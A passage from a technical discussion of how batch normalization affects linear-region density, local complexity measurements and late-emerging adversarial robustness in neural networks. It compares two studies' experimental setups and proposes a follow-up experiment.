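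Batch normalization could therefore start training with the boundaries already between two well-separated classes, where region migration would put them. The theorem doesn't establish whether batch normalization raises the density around individual images, because that depends on how the data are spread in each neuron's direction. Humayun and colleagues did find a higher density around images in their neighbourhood counts. Qi and colleagues found a higher density in squares around the centre of the data, which may be far from any single image when there are many inputs.

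The two studies also cover different periods of training. Qi and colleagues trained on 200 examples in batches of 64 for 100 passes, which is 400 steps. Humayun and colleagues saw robustness appear after about 10,000 steps, so the newer experiments were too short to show whether the boundaries move away later. Qi and colleagues found full rank in the early layers with and without normalization, but they did not test adversarial attacks. Humayun and colleagues tested attacks but did not separate the effect of region density from that of gradient size or rank.

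This gap matters because batch normalization also changes how a network learns. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 no longer changes its output, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. Weight decay therefore has a different effect, and the gradients may develop differently. Any of these changes could remove late robustness even if region density is not the cause.

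Comparing LC across the two kinds of network also requires care in choosing where to add noise. LC is defined with noise added to the biases, but during training a batch-normalized layer cancels any change to its original bias, so the noise would not move the boundaries. One could instead fix the averages and standard deviations after training and add the noise to the shift $\beta$. If a neuron's pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\gamma=1$, its boundary then moves a tenth as far as it would if the same noise were added to the original bias with those statistics fixed. This choice can change LC even though the trained network stays the same.

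A more informative experiment would be to train a batch-normalized network with the region term of Croce and colleagues, which pushes region boundaries away from the training points. If late robustness returned while the ratio of margin to gradient size stayed the same, region density would probably explain why it was absent. If it returned only when that ratio improved, the gradients would be the better explanation.
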